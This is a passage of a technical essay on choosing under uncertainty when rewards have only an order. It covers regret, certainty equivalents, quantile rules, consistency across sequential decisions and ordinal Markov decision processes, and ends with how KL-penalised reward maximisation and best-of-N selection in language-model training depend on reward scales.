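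Similar averages exist for other kinds of uncertainty. Pittarelli (2013), in *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities*, considers an agent that knows its utilities but only partly knows the probabilities. In one of his examples, the first act's expected utility lies between 4.8 and 6, and the second's between 4.7 and 950. A worst-case rule picks the first act. Pittarelli thinks most people would pick the second, and the Hurwicz average does so for any α below about 0.9999. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, consider an agent that only partly knows both its utilities and the probabilities. It has a partial ranking of outcomes, some information about which preferences are stronger, and a set of possible probability distributions. One of their approaches ranks acts by generalised intervals of expected value.

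If the agent choosing between S and G has no probabilities, G's limits widen to 0 and 1, because either state 1 or state 3 might be nearly certain. S has the same limits, so the two acts have the same Hurwicz average for every α. The method therefore offers little help under complete ignorance.

### Regret over scales

An act's regret on a given scale is the expected utility the agent loses by choosing it instead of the best act on that scale. The agent can choose the act whose largest regret across all scales is smallest.

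The difference between two acts' expected utilities is a weighted average of the differences between their chances of reaching each level. The largest possible regret for choosing A over B is therefore the largest amount by which B's chance of reaching some level exceeds A's.

| Level reached | Chance under S | Chance under G | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or better | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 in favour of S |
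| Good or better | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 in favour of G |
| Excellent | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 in favour of G |

The regret for choosing S can approach 2/3 when nearly all the distance lies between Fair and Good. The regret for choosing G can approach only 1/3, so the agent chooses G. The calculation uses only the chances and the order of the grades, so this rule is also ordinal-invariant, unlike Savage's regret rule over states.

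Like Savage's rule, it can change its choice when a new option arrives. Consider three treatments.

| Treatment | Bad | Fair | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| C | 45% | 0% | 0% | 55% |

When only A and B are available, A's largest regret is 0.4, because B is 40 points more likely to reach Good. B's is 0.3, because A is 30 points more likely to reach Excellent, so the agent takes B. If C becomes available, B's largest regret rises to 0.55, because C has a 55 per cent chance of Excellent and B has none. A's stays at 0.4 and C's is 0.45, so the agent now takes A. It switches even though comparing B with A had already shown that B cannot reach Excellent.

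### The lowest certainty equivalent

An act's *certainty equivalent* on a given scale is the guaranteed outcome that is as good as the act. With the original rewards, G's certainty equivalent is 4.67. On the square-root scale, it is an outcome whose original reward is 3.05. S has a certainty equivalent of 4 on every scale.

Suppose the agent values each act at its lowest certainty equivalent over all admissible scales. Take any outcome x that is better than Bad. Some admissible scale gives x a utility of 0.9. G's expected utility never exceeds 2/3, so on this scale G's certainty equivalent is below x. This holds for every x above Bad, so G's lowest certainty equivalent is Bad.

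A similar scale exists for any act that yields its worst outcome with positive probability p. We put the worst outcome close to 0 and x close enough to 1 that the probability p of the worst outcome makes the act worse than x. Ranking acts by their lowest certainty equivalents is therefore maximin over states, except that it ignores outcomes with zero probability. On a short list of grades, where there may be no grade exactly as good as the act, we can use the highest grade that is no better than the act. Likewise, the highest certainty equivalent is the act's best outcome, so ranking acts by it gives maximax. Averaging the two would give the Hurwicz rule over states again, which depends on the scale.

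Economists have studied the lowest certainty equivalent for smaller sets of utility functions. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) tries to explain why people favour certain gains. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, most people preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but most also preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Each option in the second choice is a quarter chance of the matching option in the first, so this pattern violates independence.

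Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce it with an agent that has only two utility functions and values each lottery at the lower of the two certainty equivalents. Under one function, the 80 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth about 2,904, less than the certain 3,000. The other function gives the lower values for the two smaller chances, about 535 for the 4,000 and 530 for the 3,000.

Their main axiom weakens independence. It says that if an agent likes a gamble at least as much as a certain reward, and we mix each with the same third lottery in the same proportion, the agent must still like the mixture with the gamble at least as much. Mixing can remove the attraction of certainty but not add to it. An agent satisfies this axiom, has a single continuous ranking of lotteries, and prefers larger certain rewards if and only if it maximises the lowest certainty equivalent over some set of continuous,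 strictly increasing utility functions. The set must be one for which this lowest value varies continuously with the lottery.

If the set contains every such function, the rule becomes maximin, which meets the other conditions but not continuity, because the lowest value does not vary continuously. For example, the agent prefers Fair for sure to a gamble that yields Bad with probability 1/n and Excellent otherwise, however large n is, even though the gamble approaches Excellent for sure as n grows.

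The same paper describes how an agent might complete a partial ranking of lotteries. If the agent cannot tell that a lottery is at least as good as a certain reward, it follows the policy "when in doubt, go with certainty" and takes the certain reward. Under mild conditions, exactly one complete ranking follows this policy.

Suppose an agent makes firm judgements only from stochastic dominance and takes a guaranteed reward when in doubt. An act is at least as good as a guaranteed reward x on every scale only if it never yields less than x. If x is above the act's worst outcome, the agent therefore can't be sure that the act is at least as good, and takes x. If x is at or below the worst outcome, the act is at least as good as x. The act must then be exactly as good as its worst outcome, so the cautious completion of stochastic dominance is maximin. The preference for certainty plays the same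 role here as weak pessimism in Maskin's theorem. Gambling when in doubt leads instead to maximax.

### Two opposite kinds of caution

The results for S and G are as follows.

| Way of valuing an act | S | G | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected utility | 0 | 1/3 | G |
| Highest expected utility | 1 | 2/3 | S |
| Largest regret | 2/3 | 1/3 | G |
| Lowest certainty equivalent | Fair | Bad | S |
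| Highest certainty equivalent | Fair | Excellent | G |

Two worst-case rules give different answers because their worst cases occur on opposite scales. Expected utility is lowest when the steps near the top are the largest, which makes a safe middle outcome worth little compared with a chance of Excellent. G's certainty equivalent is lowest when the step up from Bad is the largest. On that scale, G's expected utility is close to its maximum of 2/3, but Fair is worth close to 1, so a certain Fair is far better than G.

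A certain Fair also has no fixed expected utility, because its position between Bad and Excellent is unknown, but its certainty equivalent is always Fair. Uncertainty about the scale therefore counts against S in the first row of the table but not in the fourth. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues make this comparison with a model by Fabio Maccheroni, which uses the lowest expected utility over a set of utility functions. Maccheroni's model gives even certain outcomes several values, so it cannot explain why certainty is attractive, and he did not intend it to.

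A doctor who judges options by their lowest expected utility accepts a one-in-three risk of Bad for the patient because Fair might be hardly any better. This protects the patient from a safe but nearly worthless result, but few people would call it caution. Judging options by their lowest certainty equivalent is closer to the ordinary meaning of caution, but it is as extreme as maximin.

### Which outcomes get 0 and 1

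The limits on expected utility depend on fixing Bad at 0 and Excellent at 1. Suppose the grades also include Dangerous, which is worse than Bad, and Perfect, which is better than Excellent. Neither S nor G can yield either of them.

| Fixed at 0 and 1 | Limits for S | Limits for G | Hurwicz average favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad and Excellent | 0 and 1 | 1/3 and 2/3 | G if α > 1/2, S if α < 1/2 |
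| Dangerous and Excellent | 0 and 1 | 1/3 and 1 | G unless α = 0 |
| Bad and Perfect | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2/3 | S unless α = 1 |
| Dangerous and Perfect | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | neither |

Outcomes that cannot occur can decide the agent's choice here, though they should not affect it. The agent could use only the worst and best outcomes that the available acts might yield, but then adding an act with a small chance of Dangerous would change how it ranks the other acts.

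The regret rule passes this test. S and G are both certain to do better than Dangerous and worse than Perfect, so the new grades add only differences of zero. But the rule's choice can change if we fix the values of other outcomes. Suppose we set Fair to 0 and Excellent to 1. Bad can then be any negative number, so the regret for choosing G has no upper limit. The regret for choosing S still cannot exceed 2/3, so the agent chooses S. If we instead set Bad to 0 and Fair to 1, Excellent can be arbitrarily large, so the regret for choosing S has no upper limit and the agent chooses G.

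These families contain the same scales with different zeros and units, so each scale recommends the same act as before and only the sizes of the regrets change. To compare losses on different scales, the agent needs a common unit. Fixing the values of Bad and Excellent supplies one by assuming that the distance between them is equally important on every scale. A planner makes the same kind of assumption when it compares Ann's gains with Bob's, but here the agent is comparing two hypotheses about one patient. The patient's choices among lotteries cannot test the assumption, because they do not determine the unit of utility.

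Certainty equivalents avoid the problem, because multiplying a utility function by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change which certain outcome is as good as a given act.

### A probability for each scale

A Bayesian agent would assign probabilities to the scales and maximise the average of an act's expected utilities. We can average in either order. If ū(x) is the average number that the scales give to outcome x, then

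average over scales of E[u(act)] = E[ū(act)].

The agent behaves exactly as if it knew that ū was the true scale. Its uncertainty about the distances affects its choices only through ū, which has distances like any other scale.

If every pair of positions with 0 < f < g < 1 is equally likely, Fair has an average position of 1/3 and Good has an average position of 2/3. S is then worth 1/3 and G is worth 5/9, so the agent takes G. This distribution is no more neutral than assuming equal steps between the grades from the start, because both give the same average positions. The agent's choice also depends on how finely we divide the scale. If we add three grades between Bad and Fair, a uniform distribution moves Fair up to 4/6 and Good to 5/6. S is then worth 0.67 and G 0.61, so the agent takes S, even though neither act can yield any of the new grades.

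The units of the scales can also reverse the choice. Suppose the original table and the square-root table each have a probability of one half. If we average the numbers directly, S is worth (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and G is worth (4.67 + 1.75)/2 = 3.21. If we first divide each table by its highest entry, so that Excellent is 1 in both, S is worth 0.556 and G 0.550. The choice switches to S because dividing the original table by 9 and the square-root table by only 3 triples the square-root table's relative weight.

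The computer scientist Craig Boutilier examines this method in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (2003). He warns that the method's decisions are sensitive to exactly how the utility functions are represented, and uses the axioms of decision theory to work out when it gives sensible results.

A distribution over scales is reasonable when it comes from evidence. A doctor who had measured a hundred earlier patients' attitudes to risk could use their average scale for a new patient, provided the doctor had grounds for comparing units between patients. Those measurements contain information about the distances between outcomes. An agent that knows only the order of its rewards has no such information from which to derive a distribution.

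### Asking one question about risk

The agent may not need the whole scale. Suppose the patient says that an even chance of Excellent or Bad (9 or 0 in the original table) is better than a certain Fair, which is 4. The even chance has an expected utility of 1/2 on every scale, so f must be less than 1/2. Since g is greater than f,

(1 + g)/3 > (1 + f)/3 > f,

where the last step holds exactly when f < 1/2. G therefore has the higher expected utility on every remaining scale. The patient has revealed only one bound on one distance, but this settles the choice, and the agent needs no rule for handling disagreement between scales.

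If the answer is instead that f is greater than 1/2, the better choice still depends on g. G is better when g exceeds 3f − 1, and S is better when g is below it. But the largest regret for choosing S falls from 2/3 to 1/6, while the largest regret for choosing G remains 1/3, so under the regret rule the agent should now choose S.

This type of question is called a *standard gamble*, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale is built from such questions. Wang and Boutilier compare procedures for choosing them to reduce the largest regret with as few questions as possible. For S and G, the best single question about Fair asks whether the patient prefers Fair for certain or a 60 per cent chance of Excellent, with Bad otherwise. If she prefers Fair, the agent takes S, and if she prefers the gamble, it takes G. Either way, its regret is at most 1/15, compared with 1/3 before the question. Neither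 answer proves which act is better. Asking about the even gamble might prove it, so the agent must choose between that chance of certainty and a small loss whatever the answer.

Further questions take time and effort. According to *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, an optimal decision is usually possible without full knowledge of a person's preferences, and an agent can ignore information when the effort of obtaining it outweighs the improvement in the decision. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, stop asking when the expected loss from their current recommendation falls below a set threshold. Their stopping rule requires a probability distribution over utility functions, which brings the difficulties described above. Computing the largest regret requires a common unit but no such distribution.

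With many outcomes and answers, the calculation becomes an optimisation problem. Each answer about lotteries restricts the possible utilities; the answer about the even chance, for example, requires f < 1/2. Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, consider all the utility functions that agree with a person's known choices between lotteries and have a given shape, such as one that implies risk aversion. They provide tractable ways to maximise the lowest expected utility or certainty equivalent over these functions, and to choose under stochastic dominance constraints.

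Knowing the shape of the utility function can change which option a rule selects, but it requires rewards that can be measured in equal units. Suppose the rewards 0, 4, 5 and 9 are thousands of pounds, and the agent knows that each further pound is worth no more to the patient than the one before. The utility of £4,000 must then be at least 4/9, and the largest regret for choosing S falls to 2/27. The largest regret for choosing G is still 1/3, so the regret rule switches from G to S. Ranking by lowest expected utility still puts G first, by 14/27 to 4/9, and ranking by lowest certainty equivalent still puts S first. If the rewards were grades of recovery, the assumption would have no clear meaning, because there would be no equal units of recovery for the patient to value less and less.

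## Do these rules work for decisions taken in several steps?

A course of treatment or a long journey involves several choices, with rewards along the way. An agent that knows only the order of those rewards can't always tell which plan yields more overall, even when nothing depends on chance. Suppose one plan yields a reward of 0 and then 3, and another yields 1 and then 1. The totals are 3 and 2. Replacing each reward with its square root keeps the rewards in the same order but changes the totals to 1.73 and 2, so the second plan now has the higher total. *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (2019), which studies programs that search through possible moves in a game, also notes that a program cannot simply add up rewards without knowing the distances between them.

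An agent that can rank *histories*, or complete sequences of events, does not need to add up rewards. If each action has only one possible result, each plan produces one history, and the agent chooses the plan whose history ranks highest. It has no reason to change its mind halfway, because the histories that are still possible keep the same order. But the agent must know more to rank histories than to rank individual steps. With five possible grades at each of ten steps, there are 9,765,625 sequences to rank, or 1,001 if only the number of times each grade occurs matters.

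When results are uncertain, even an agent with a complete ranking of histories faces a new problem. In the examples below, each number stands for a whole history.

### Working backwards

Under uncertainty, a plan has to specify what the agent will do in every situation that might arise. The agent can judge a plan from the start by collecting all the outcomes the plan might lead to and applying its decision rule once to all of them. It can also work backwards, finding the best act at each of the last decisions, replacing each of these decisions with the value of its best act, and then doing the same for the decisions before them.

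Working backwards takes much less effort than comparing every plan. With four decisions in a row, each between two acts with two possible results, there are 32,768 plans but only 85 points at which the agent might have to decide. Fargier and Guillaume (2018), in *Sequential decision making under uncertainty*, give a condition under which the plan found this way is also the best when judged from the start. The condition, which they call *weak monotonicity*, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when we add the same further possibilities to both.

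Expected utility passes because the average of the branch averages, weighted by the branches' probabilities, is the overall average. Maximin and maximax also pass, because the lowest of the branches' lowest rewards is the lowest reward overall, and the highest of their highest rewards is the highest overall. An agent using maximin or maximax can therefore plan backwards on every admissible scale.

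If an agent uses maximin to choose a whole plan at the start, it can accept a plan that includes a worse choice than necessary. Suppose an unknown event leads either to a reward of 0 or to a choice between 4 and 5. The worst outcome is 0 whichever reward the agent plans to take, so maximin ranks the two plans equally, even though the agent will prefer 5 when the choice arrives. Working backwards avoids this mistake because the agent settles the later choice first. Lexicographic maximin avoids it even when the agent chooses the whole plan at the start, because it also compares the second-worst outcomes. The agent can also work backwards with lexicographic maximin, but it must then pass back each branch's whole list of outcomes instead of one value.

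Worst-case reasoning is less reliable when the agent has some information about probabilities. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) shows that when statisticians choose a procedure for its worst-case guarantee before they see any data, the procedure may give advice that is no longer credible once the data arrive. The paper proposes criteria that take the worst case only after the data are in, over a set of probability distributions that depends on the data.

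### The Hurwicz rule gives two answers

Suppose an agent uses the Hurwicz rule with α = 1/2 and does not know which of two situations will arise. The first leads to 0 or 8, and the second always leads to 8. If the agent works backwards, it scores the situations at 4 and 8, and the whole prospect at 6. If it considers all the final outcomes together from the start, they range from 0 to 8, so it scores the prospect at 4. An agent offered a certain 5 instead would therefore reject it when working backwards but accept it when judging from the start.

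Giang (2012) proves in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* that every α strictly between 0 and 1 leads to such conflicts. For example, an act that yields 0 or 1 scores 1 − α. Suppose the agent will first receive news that either reveals the outcome is 0 or leaves both outcomes possible. If both remain possible, the agent knows no more than before, so the act still scores 1 − α. Before the news arrives, the agent therefore faces either 0 or 1 − α, which scores (1 − α)². The agent cannot act on the news, so this score should equal the original 1 − α, but it does so only when α is 0 or 1.

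Giang also works out which rules pass this test, among those that rank all acts and whose values depend continuously on the worst and best outcomes. In every rule that passes, the agent fixes a reference outcome a and values each act at the median of its worst outcome, its best outcome, and a. The rule is maximin if a is the worst possible outcome and maximax if a is the best. With a = Good, the gamble G is worth Good and the steady act S is worth Fair, so the agent takes G. With a = Weak, G is worth Weak and S is still worth Fair, so the agent takes S.

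This rule needs no distances, provided that a, like the threshold in Manski's rule, is an outcome and not a number. Maskin's ordinality excludes the rule for giving one outcome a special role. The rule is also unattractive in two ways. The agent is indifferent between any two acts whose ranges include a, and it is oddly cautious when an act's outcomes are all better than a, judging the act by its worst outcome, but judges an act by its best outcome when they are all worse.

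Fargier and Guillaume propose two rules that reverse this pattern. In both, the agent sets a grade e as the lowest acceptable outcome. A cautious agent values an act at its worst outcome if any outcome falls below e, and at its best outcome otherwise. A bold agent values an act at its best outcome if any outcome reaches e, and at its worst otherwise. Both rules use only the order of the rewards and satisfy weak monotonicity. Giang's theorem does not cover them because the values they assign can jump. For example, if e is Fair, the cautious agent values an act that yields Fair or Excellent at Excellent, but one that yields Weak or Excellent at Weak.

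Fargier and Guillaume also criticise the Hurwicz rule for skipping compromises. Whatever α is, the rule never selects the middle one of three acts whose worst and best outcomes are (0.55, 0.55), (0.39, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9). The cautious rule selects it when e is above 0.2 and at most 0.39. But this criticism depends on the scale. If we renumber 0.39 as 0.54 and 0.7 as 0.89, the order stays the same, and at α = 1/2 the middle act scores 0.715 against 0.55 for each of the others.

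### Extending the Hurwicz rule to decision trees

Conflicting scores can make an agent abandon its own plan. *Deciding under ignorance* (Dubois, Fargier and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which the agent does not know which of two situations it will face.

| Situation | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 10 or 20 | B: 2 or 25 |
| 2 | C: 1 or 19 | D: 0 or 24 |

Judged from the start, the best plan is to choose B in situation 1 and C in situation 2. Its worst outcome is 1 and its best is 25, and no other plan improves on either. But if α is 1/2, A scores 15 and B scores 13.5 in situation 1, while D scores 12 and C scores 10 in situation 2, so the agent wants to switch to A in the first and to D in the second. The same happens for every α between 5/13 and 5/6. Switching in both situations leaves the agent with a plan whose worst outcome is 0 and whose best is 24, both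 lower than in the original plan.

The reversal occurs because the extreme outcomes of one situation can make those of the other irrelevant until the agent knows which situation it is in. At the start, B's low outcome of 2 does not lower the worst possible outcome, since C might yield 1 anyway. Once the agent knows it is in situation 1, C's outcomes no longer matter, and the 2 counts against B.

One response is *resolute choice*, which means choosing the best plan at the start and keeping to it. Dubois and colleagues doubt that people can always accept this, because it requires them to choose B when they would rather have A. The decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray developed another response, which treats the agent at each decision as a separate self. Later selves veto plans they would not carry out, which leaves only A and D in the example, and the first self picks from those.

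Dubois and colleagues prefer a third method, in which the agent evaluates earlier decisions by treating the score of the best later act as a guaranteed reward. At α = 1/2, A and D are worth 15 and 12, so the plan that combines them is worth 13.5, and the agent never wants to depart from it. However, the value of a plan then depends on when the agent learns things. If it learned everything at once, the same plan would be worth only 12. Dubois and colleagues accept this because they think reducing a tree to a list of outcomes discards information about what the agent will know at each point.

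That argument is good when the knowledge can affect a later choice, but weaker for the prospect that scored 6 or 4, where the agent had no later choice to make. All three methods still use Hurwicz scores, so they need the distances between outcomes.

### Quantiles of quantiles

Quantile rules have a similar problem. Suppose three branches are equally likely, and each leads to three equally likely outcomes: 0, 5 and 5 in each of the first two branches, and 0, 0 and 0 in the third. The medians of the branches are 5, 5 and 0, so working backwards gives a median of 5. But five of the nine outcomes are 0, so the overall median is 0. An agent that could have a certain 4 instead would take the gamble if it worked backwards, but refuse it if it used the overall median.

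A median maximiser also changes its mind in the earlier example where S and G share a one-third risk of Bad. At the start it plans to take S, but it prefers G if it learns that it has escaped the shared risk.

Working backwards with a fixed τ removes the change of mind, but small risks can then accumulate. An agent with τ = 0.05 will not take a single 5 per cent risk of Bad to get something better than its certain alternative. If it faces ten 4 per cent risks in a row, however, it ignores each one, although together they give a 34 per cent chance of Bad.

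Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, consider it debatable to choose afresh at every step, because the resulting sequence of choices may be dominated by another. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) gives an example for a different rule, in which the weights of events do not add up like probabilities. The agent correctly predicts its own later choices and still ends up with a dominated plan. Gilbert and colleagues therefore commit to the plan that is best at the start. They leave for future work a compromise that looks for a plan that also does reasonably well from every later point.

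An agent can also stay with its plan by adjusting τ as it goes. In the example with the shared risk, the overall chance of Bad must stay below 1/2 for the median to be better than Bad. The shared risk accounts for 1/3, which leaves 1/6. The agent reaches its choice with probability 2/3, so it can then accept a chance of Bad below (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. If it ranks acts by their 1/4-quantile at that point, it still prefers S, as planned. *Quantile Markov Decision Process* (2017) includes this adjustment in its method, where the value of a position depends on the current quantile level as well as the position.

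The agent then has to remember more, and past risks affect its decisions. Someone who has just survived a one-in-three danger would choose more cautiously than someone who faces the same options but was never in danger. Expected utility never requires an agent to take past risks into account when the outcomes ahead are the same.

### The recursive quantile model

The economists Luciano de Castro and Antonio Galvao take the backward method as the definition of value, so that no conflict with another method arises. In the model of de Castro and Galvao (2018), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, an agent values a plan by

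V(now) = u(today's reward) + β × Q_τ[V(next period)],

where Q_τ is the τ-quantile and β, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of the future. They prove that such an agent never wants to depart from its plan.

If the agent receives only one reward, at a fixed final date, the formula involves no addition, so the value is a quantile of quantiles and depends only on order. With rewards at several dates, however, the agent adds utilities and again needs to know the distances between them. With β = 0.9, a plan that yields 0 and then 3 is worth 2.7, while a plan that yields 1 and then 1 is worth 1.9. Taking square roots of the rewards keeps their order but changes the plans' values to 1.56 and 1.9, so the agent now prefers the second plan.

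In *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences* (de Castro, Galvao and Nunes, 2025), τ alone represents the agent's attitude to risk, as it does in a single choice. The curvature of u determines how readily the agent gives up reward in one period for reward in another. Expected utility uses one function for both. Many economists consider this a defect, because willingness to accept uneven consumption and tolerance of risk seem to be different things.

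De Castro and Galvao acknowledge that the sum has a "cardinal" flavour while the quantile is purely ordinal, but reply that both follow from axioms about respecting order. However, their ordinality axiom concerns a change in the scale of consumption in one period while the others stay fixed, whereas an agent that knows only the order of its rewards has to allow the same change in every period. The distances in their model come from the agent's preferences among streams of consumption, such as whether it would rather have 0 and then 3 or 1 and then 1.

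The value of a plan also depends on when uncertainty resolves. A median maximiser with β close to 1 values the nine outcomes in the earlier example at nearly 5 if it learns the branch first, and at nearly 0 if it learns everything at once. It would therefore accept somewhat worse outcomes in order to learn them gradually, even though it cannot use the early news. A drawback of this kind is hard to avoid. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) point out in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* that, for general sets of choices, standard models cannot combine consistency over time, separate attitudes to time and risk, and indifference to when risks resolve.

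Economists have nevertheless found the model useful where consumption has a natural unit. De Castro, Galvao and Nunes extend it to discrete choices and solve a savings problem and a job-search problem in which workers can lose the jobs they find. Liu, de Castro and Galvao (2026) develop a way to estimate τ together with the willingness to shift consumption over time, and apply it to a consumption model with several assets. De Castro and colleagues also cite an experiment in which quantile preferences described between 30 and 50 per cent of participants better than expected utility did. This evidence is about how people choose, so it offers little guidance on how an agent that knows only the order of its rewards should choose.

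### Planning with grades as rewards

Computer scientists usually study repeated decisions as *Markov decision processes*. The agent moves between states and receives a reward at every step. Its action in each state determines how likely each possible next state is. A *policy* specifies how the agent acts. According to *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019), Paul Weng extended the framework in 2011 to rewards that have an order but no magnitudes.

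Weng's 2011 and 2012 models measure how often a policy yields each grade of reward and use linear programming to find the policy with the best quantile. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a learning program that stores a distribution of the grades that follow each action, instead of the usual expected sum. Counting grades avoids adding them, but it loses information about which grades occur in the same run. For example, one policy might alternate between Bad and Excellent in every run, while another yields only Bad in half its runs and only Excellent in the other half. Both yield each grade equally often, so the counts cannot distinguish them.

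*Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a later paper on planning by sampling possible futures, looks for the *Borda winner*, the action whose result has the highest average chance of beating the results of the other actions. This average depends on which other actions are available. G beats S with a probability of 2/3, so G wins when they are the only two actions. Adding two actions that are worse than S, one yielding a certain 2 and the other a certain 3, makes S the winner. S always beats both and averages 7/9, while G beats each of them with a probability of 2/3 and so still averages 2/3.

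Gilbert, Weng and Xu take quantiles over whole histories. Their algorithm starts with a target in the ranking of histories and finds the policy with the highest chance of beating it. This is Manski's threshold rule, a special case of expected utility, so working backwards from the last step finds this policy. If the chance exceeds 1 − τ, some policy has a τ-quantile above the target, and the algorithm tries a higher target. Otherwise it tries a lower one. Each round halves the number of remaining targets, so a ranking with 1,000 levels takes ten rounds.

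The policy has to take account of the past, because whether a risk is worth taking depends on how close the history so far has come to the target. Gilbert and colleagues prove that the agent only needs to remember its current position and the value of the history up to that point, and that it never needs to randomise. They also show that, without a final date, the current position alone may not be enough to choose the best action. In their example, the agent can leave with a reward of 1 or gamble. With probability 0.1, the gamble yields 1 and lets the agent stay; otherwise, it yields −1 and makes the agent leave. Rewards lose a tenth of their weight with each step. For τ = 0.95, the quantile is 0.1 if the agent always gambles, 1 if it leaves at once, and 1.9 if it gambles once and then leaves, so it does best by acting differently the second time it is in the same position.

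Gilbert and colleagues measured the algorithm's running time on randomly generated problems with 250 to 2,250 positions, five actions and five steps. They also tested it on the problem of choosing how many of a data centre's 20, 30 or 40 servers to switch on, which has 2,700 positions with 30 servers. Running time grew with the number of positions, but the data-centre problem took much less time than the random ones. In another test, with 100 positions and a skewed distribution of rewards, the policy with the highest mean had a low chance of a high reward. The policy with the best 0.1-quantile maximised the reward that could be secured with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

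These tests show that one can compute quantile policies for problems of moderate size. They do not test the method with purely ordinal information, because Gilbert and colleagues used numerical rewards for simplicity, and these already determine a ranking of histories. Without numbers, somebody would have to supply the ranking. The search itself needs few comparisons, but keeping track of every partial history that might still matter could take much more work.

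### When every policy can reach every outcome

Maximin and maximax passed the test of working backwards, but they often fail to separate policies when actions have random results. Suppose an agent moves across a grid, and each move has a 1 per cent chance of going in a random direction. Given enough steps, the agent could end up on any square, including the best and the worst, whatever policy it follows. Maximin and maximax therefore both rank all policies equal.

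Some of the tied policies have very different chances of good and bad outcomes. One policy might reach the best square with probability 99 per cent and the worst with probability one in a million, while another has these chances reversed. Every rule that uses only the worst and best outcomes ranks the two equally, including the Hurwicz rule for any α and Giang's rule for any reference outcome. Knowing the distances between outcomes would not break the tie, because the two policies have the same extremes on every scale.

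Under complete ignorance, an agent that uses the protective criterion might still break ties between policies if it can list the possible accidents and what each policy yields in each one. An agent that knows the probabilities has simpler remedies, such as a quantile rule, which breaks many of these ties by ignoring sufficiently improbable outcomes. However, this rule brings back the conflict between planning from the start and working backwards.

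Manski's sequence of thresholds, starting from the worst outcome, also avoids that conflict. Because this rule satisfies the independence axiom, the agent can work backwards from the last decision without changing its mind later. The rule also needs only the order of the final outcomes. But its extreme caution matters more when every policy carries some risk of the worst outcome, because the agent then chooses the policy with the smallest risk, even if the difference is slight.

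## Can order alone guide systems trained on human comparisons?

Developers of language models can often ignore the problems of planning over several steps because they treat a whole response as a single action. They collect human comparisons of responses, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and train the language model to write responses with high rewards. The comparisons may determine only the order of the responses, as discussed in the third section, but the usual training method also uses the sizes of the differences between their rewards.

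### Reward maximisation with a penalty

Training starts from a *reference policy*, a language model that already writes fluent text and follows instructions. For each prompt, it gives every possible response some probability. The reward model is most reliable for responses like those it has learned from, so developers penalise the new policy for moving away from the reference policy. They look for the policy that maximises

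(average reward) − λ × (divergence from the reference policy),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The divergence is usually the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. To compute it, we divide each response's new probability by its old one, take the logarithm, and average over the responses that the new policy writes. It is zero when the two policies are the same.

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(reward/λ), then divides by a constant so the probabilities sum to 1. The results below assume three equally likely responses and λ = 1.

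| Rewards | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 0, 1, 10 | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.98% |

Both sets of rewards rank the responses in the same order, but the first policy produces one of the two worse responses a third of the time.

Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the policy, because the constant cancels. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving λ. As Kallus points out, the unit of reward stops mattering if the designer fixes the amount of divergence instead of λ. If we allow the second policy only as much divergence as the first, its probabilities become 14, 17 and 69 per cent. The two policies now produce the best response about equally often, but they still differ on the other two because the ratios between their reward gaps differ. Penalised maximisation therefore needs rewards on an interval scale.

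### Best-of-N selection

Developers can also leave the reference policy unchanged, sample N responses from it, and give the user the one that the reward model scores highest. With N = 4 and the same three responses, the best one is missing from all four draws with probability (2/3)⁴ = 16/81. The user therefore receives it with probability 65/81, or about 80 per cent, whether the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 10.

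Pukdee and colleagues give the general formula. If a single draw ranks no higher than a given response with probability F, and strictly lower with probability F⁻, then best-of-N selection returns that response with probability

Fᴺ − (F⁻)ᴺ.

For the middle response this is (2/3)⁴ − (1/3)⁴ = 15/81. The rewards enter the formula only through their order.

If the ranking is correct, best-of-N selection is better than a single draw on every admissible scale. The chance of getting a response at or below any given reward level falls from F to Fᴺ, so the selected response stochastically dominates a single draw. For the same reason, a larger N dominates a smaller one.

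### Why a correct ranking guarantees an improvement

A similar result holds for penalised maximisation, although that method uses distances. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, call a learned reward *rank-preserving* if it is higher for one response than for another whenever the true reward is. They prove that maximising any rank-preserving reward with a penalty gives a policy with a higher average true reward than the reference policy. The theorem concerns a single prompt with finitely many responses. The reference policy must give each response some probability, and at least two responses must differ in true reward.

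To see why, let R be a response's true reward and W the factor by which training multiplies its probability. For the learned rewards 0, 1 and 2, the factors are 0.27, 0.73 and 2.00. Under the reference policy W averages 1, so the gain in average true reward is

E[RW] − E[R] = E[RW] − E[R] × E[W],

which is the covariance of R and W. The factor W rises with the learned reward, and the learned reward has the responses in the right order, so a better response always has a larger factor. Two quantities that rise together in this way have a positive covariance. If the true rewards are also 0, 1 and 2, the average rises from 1 to 1.58.

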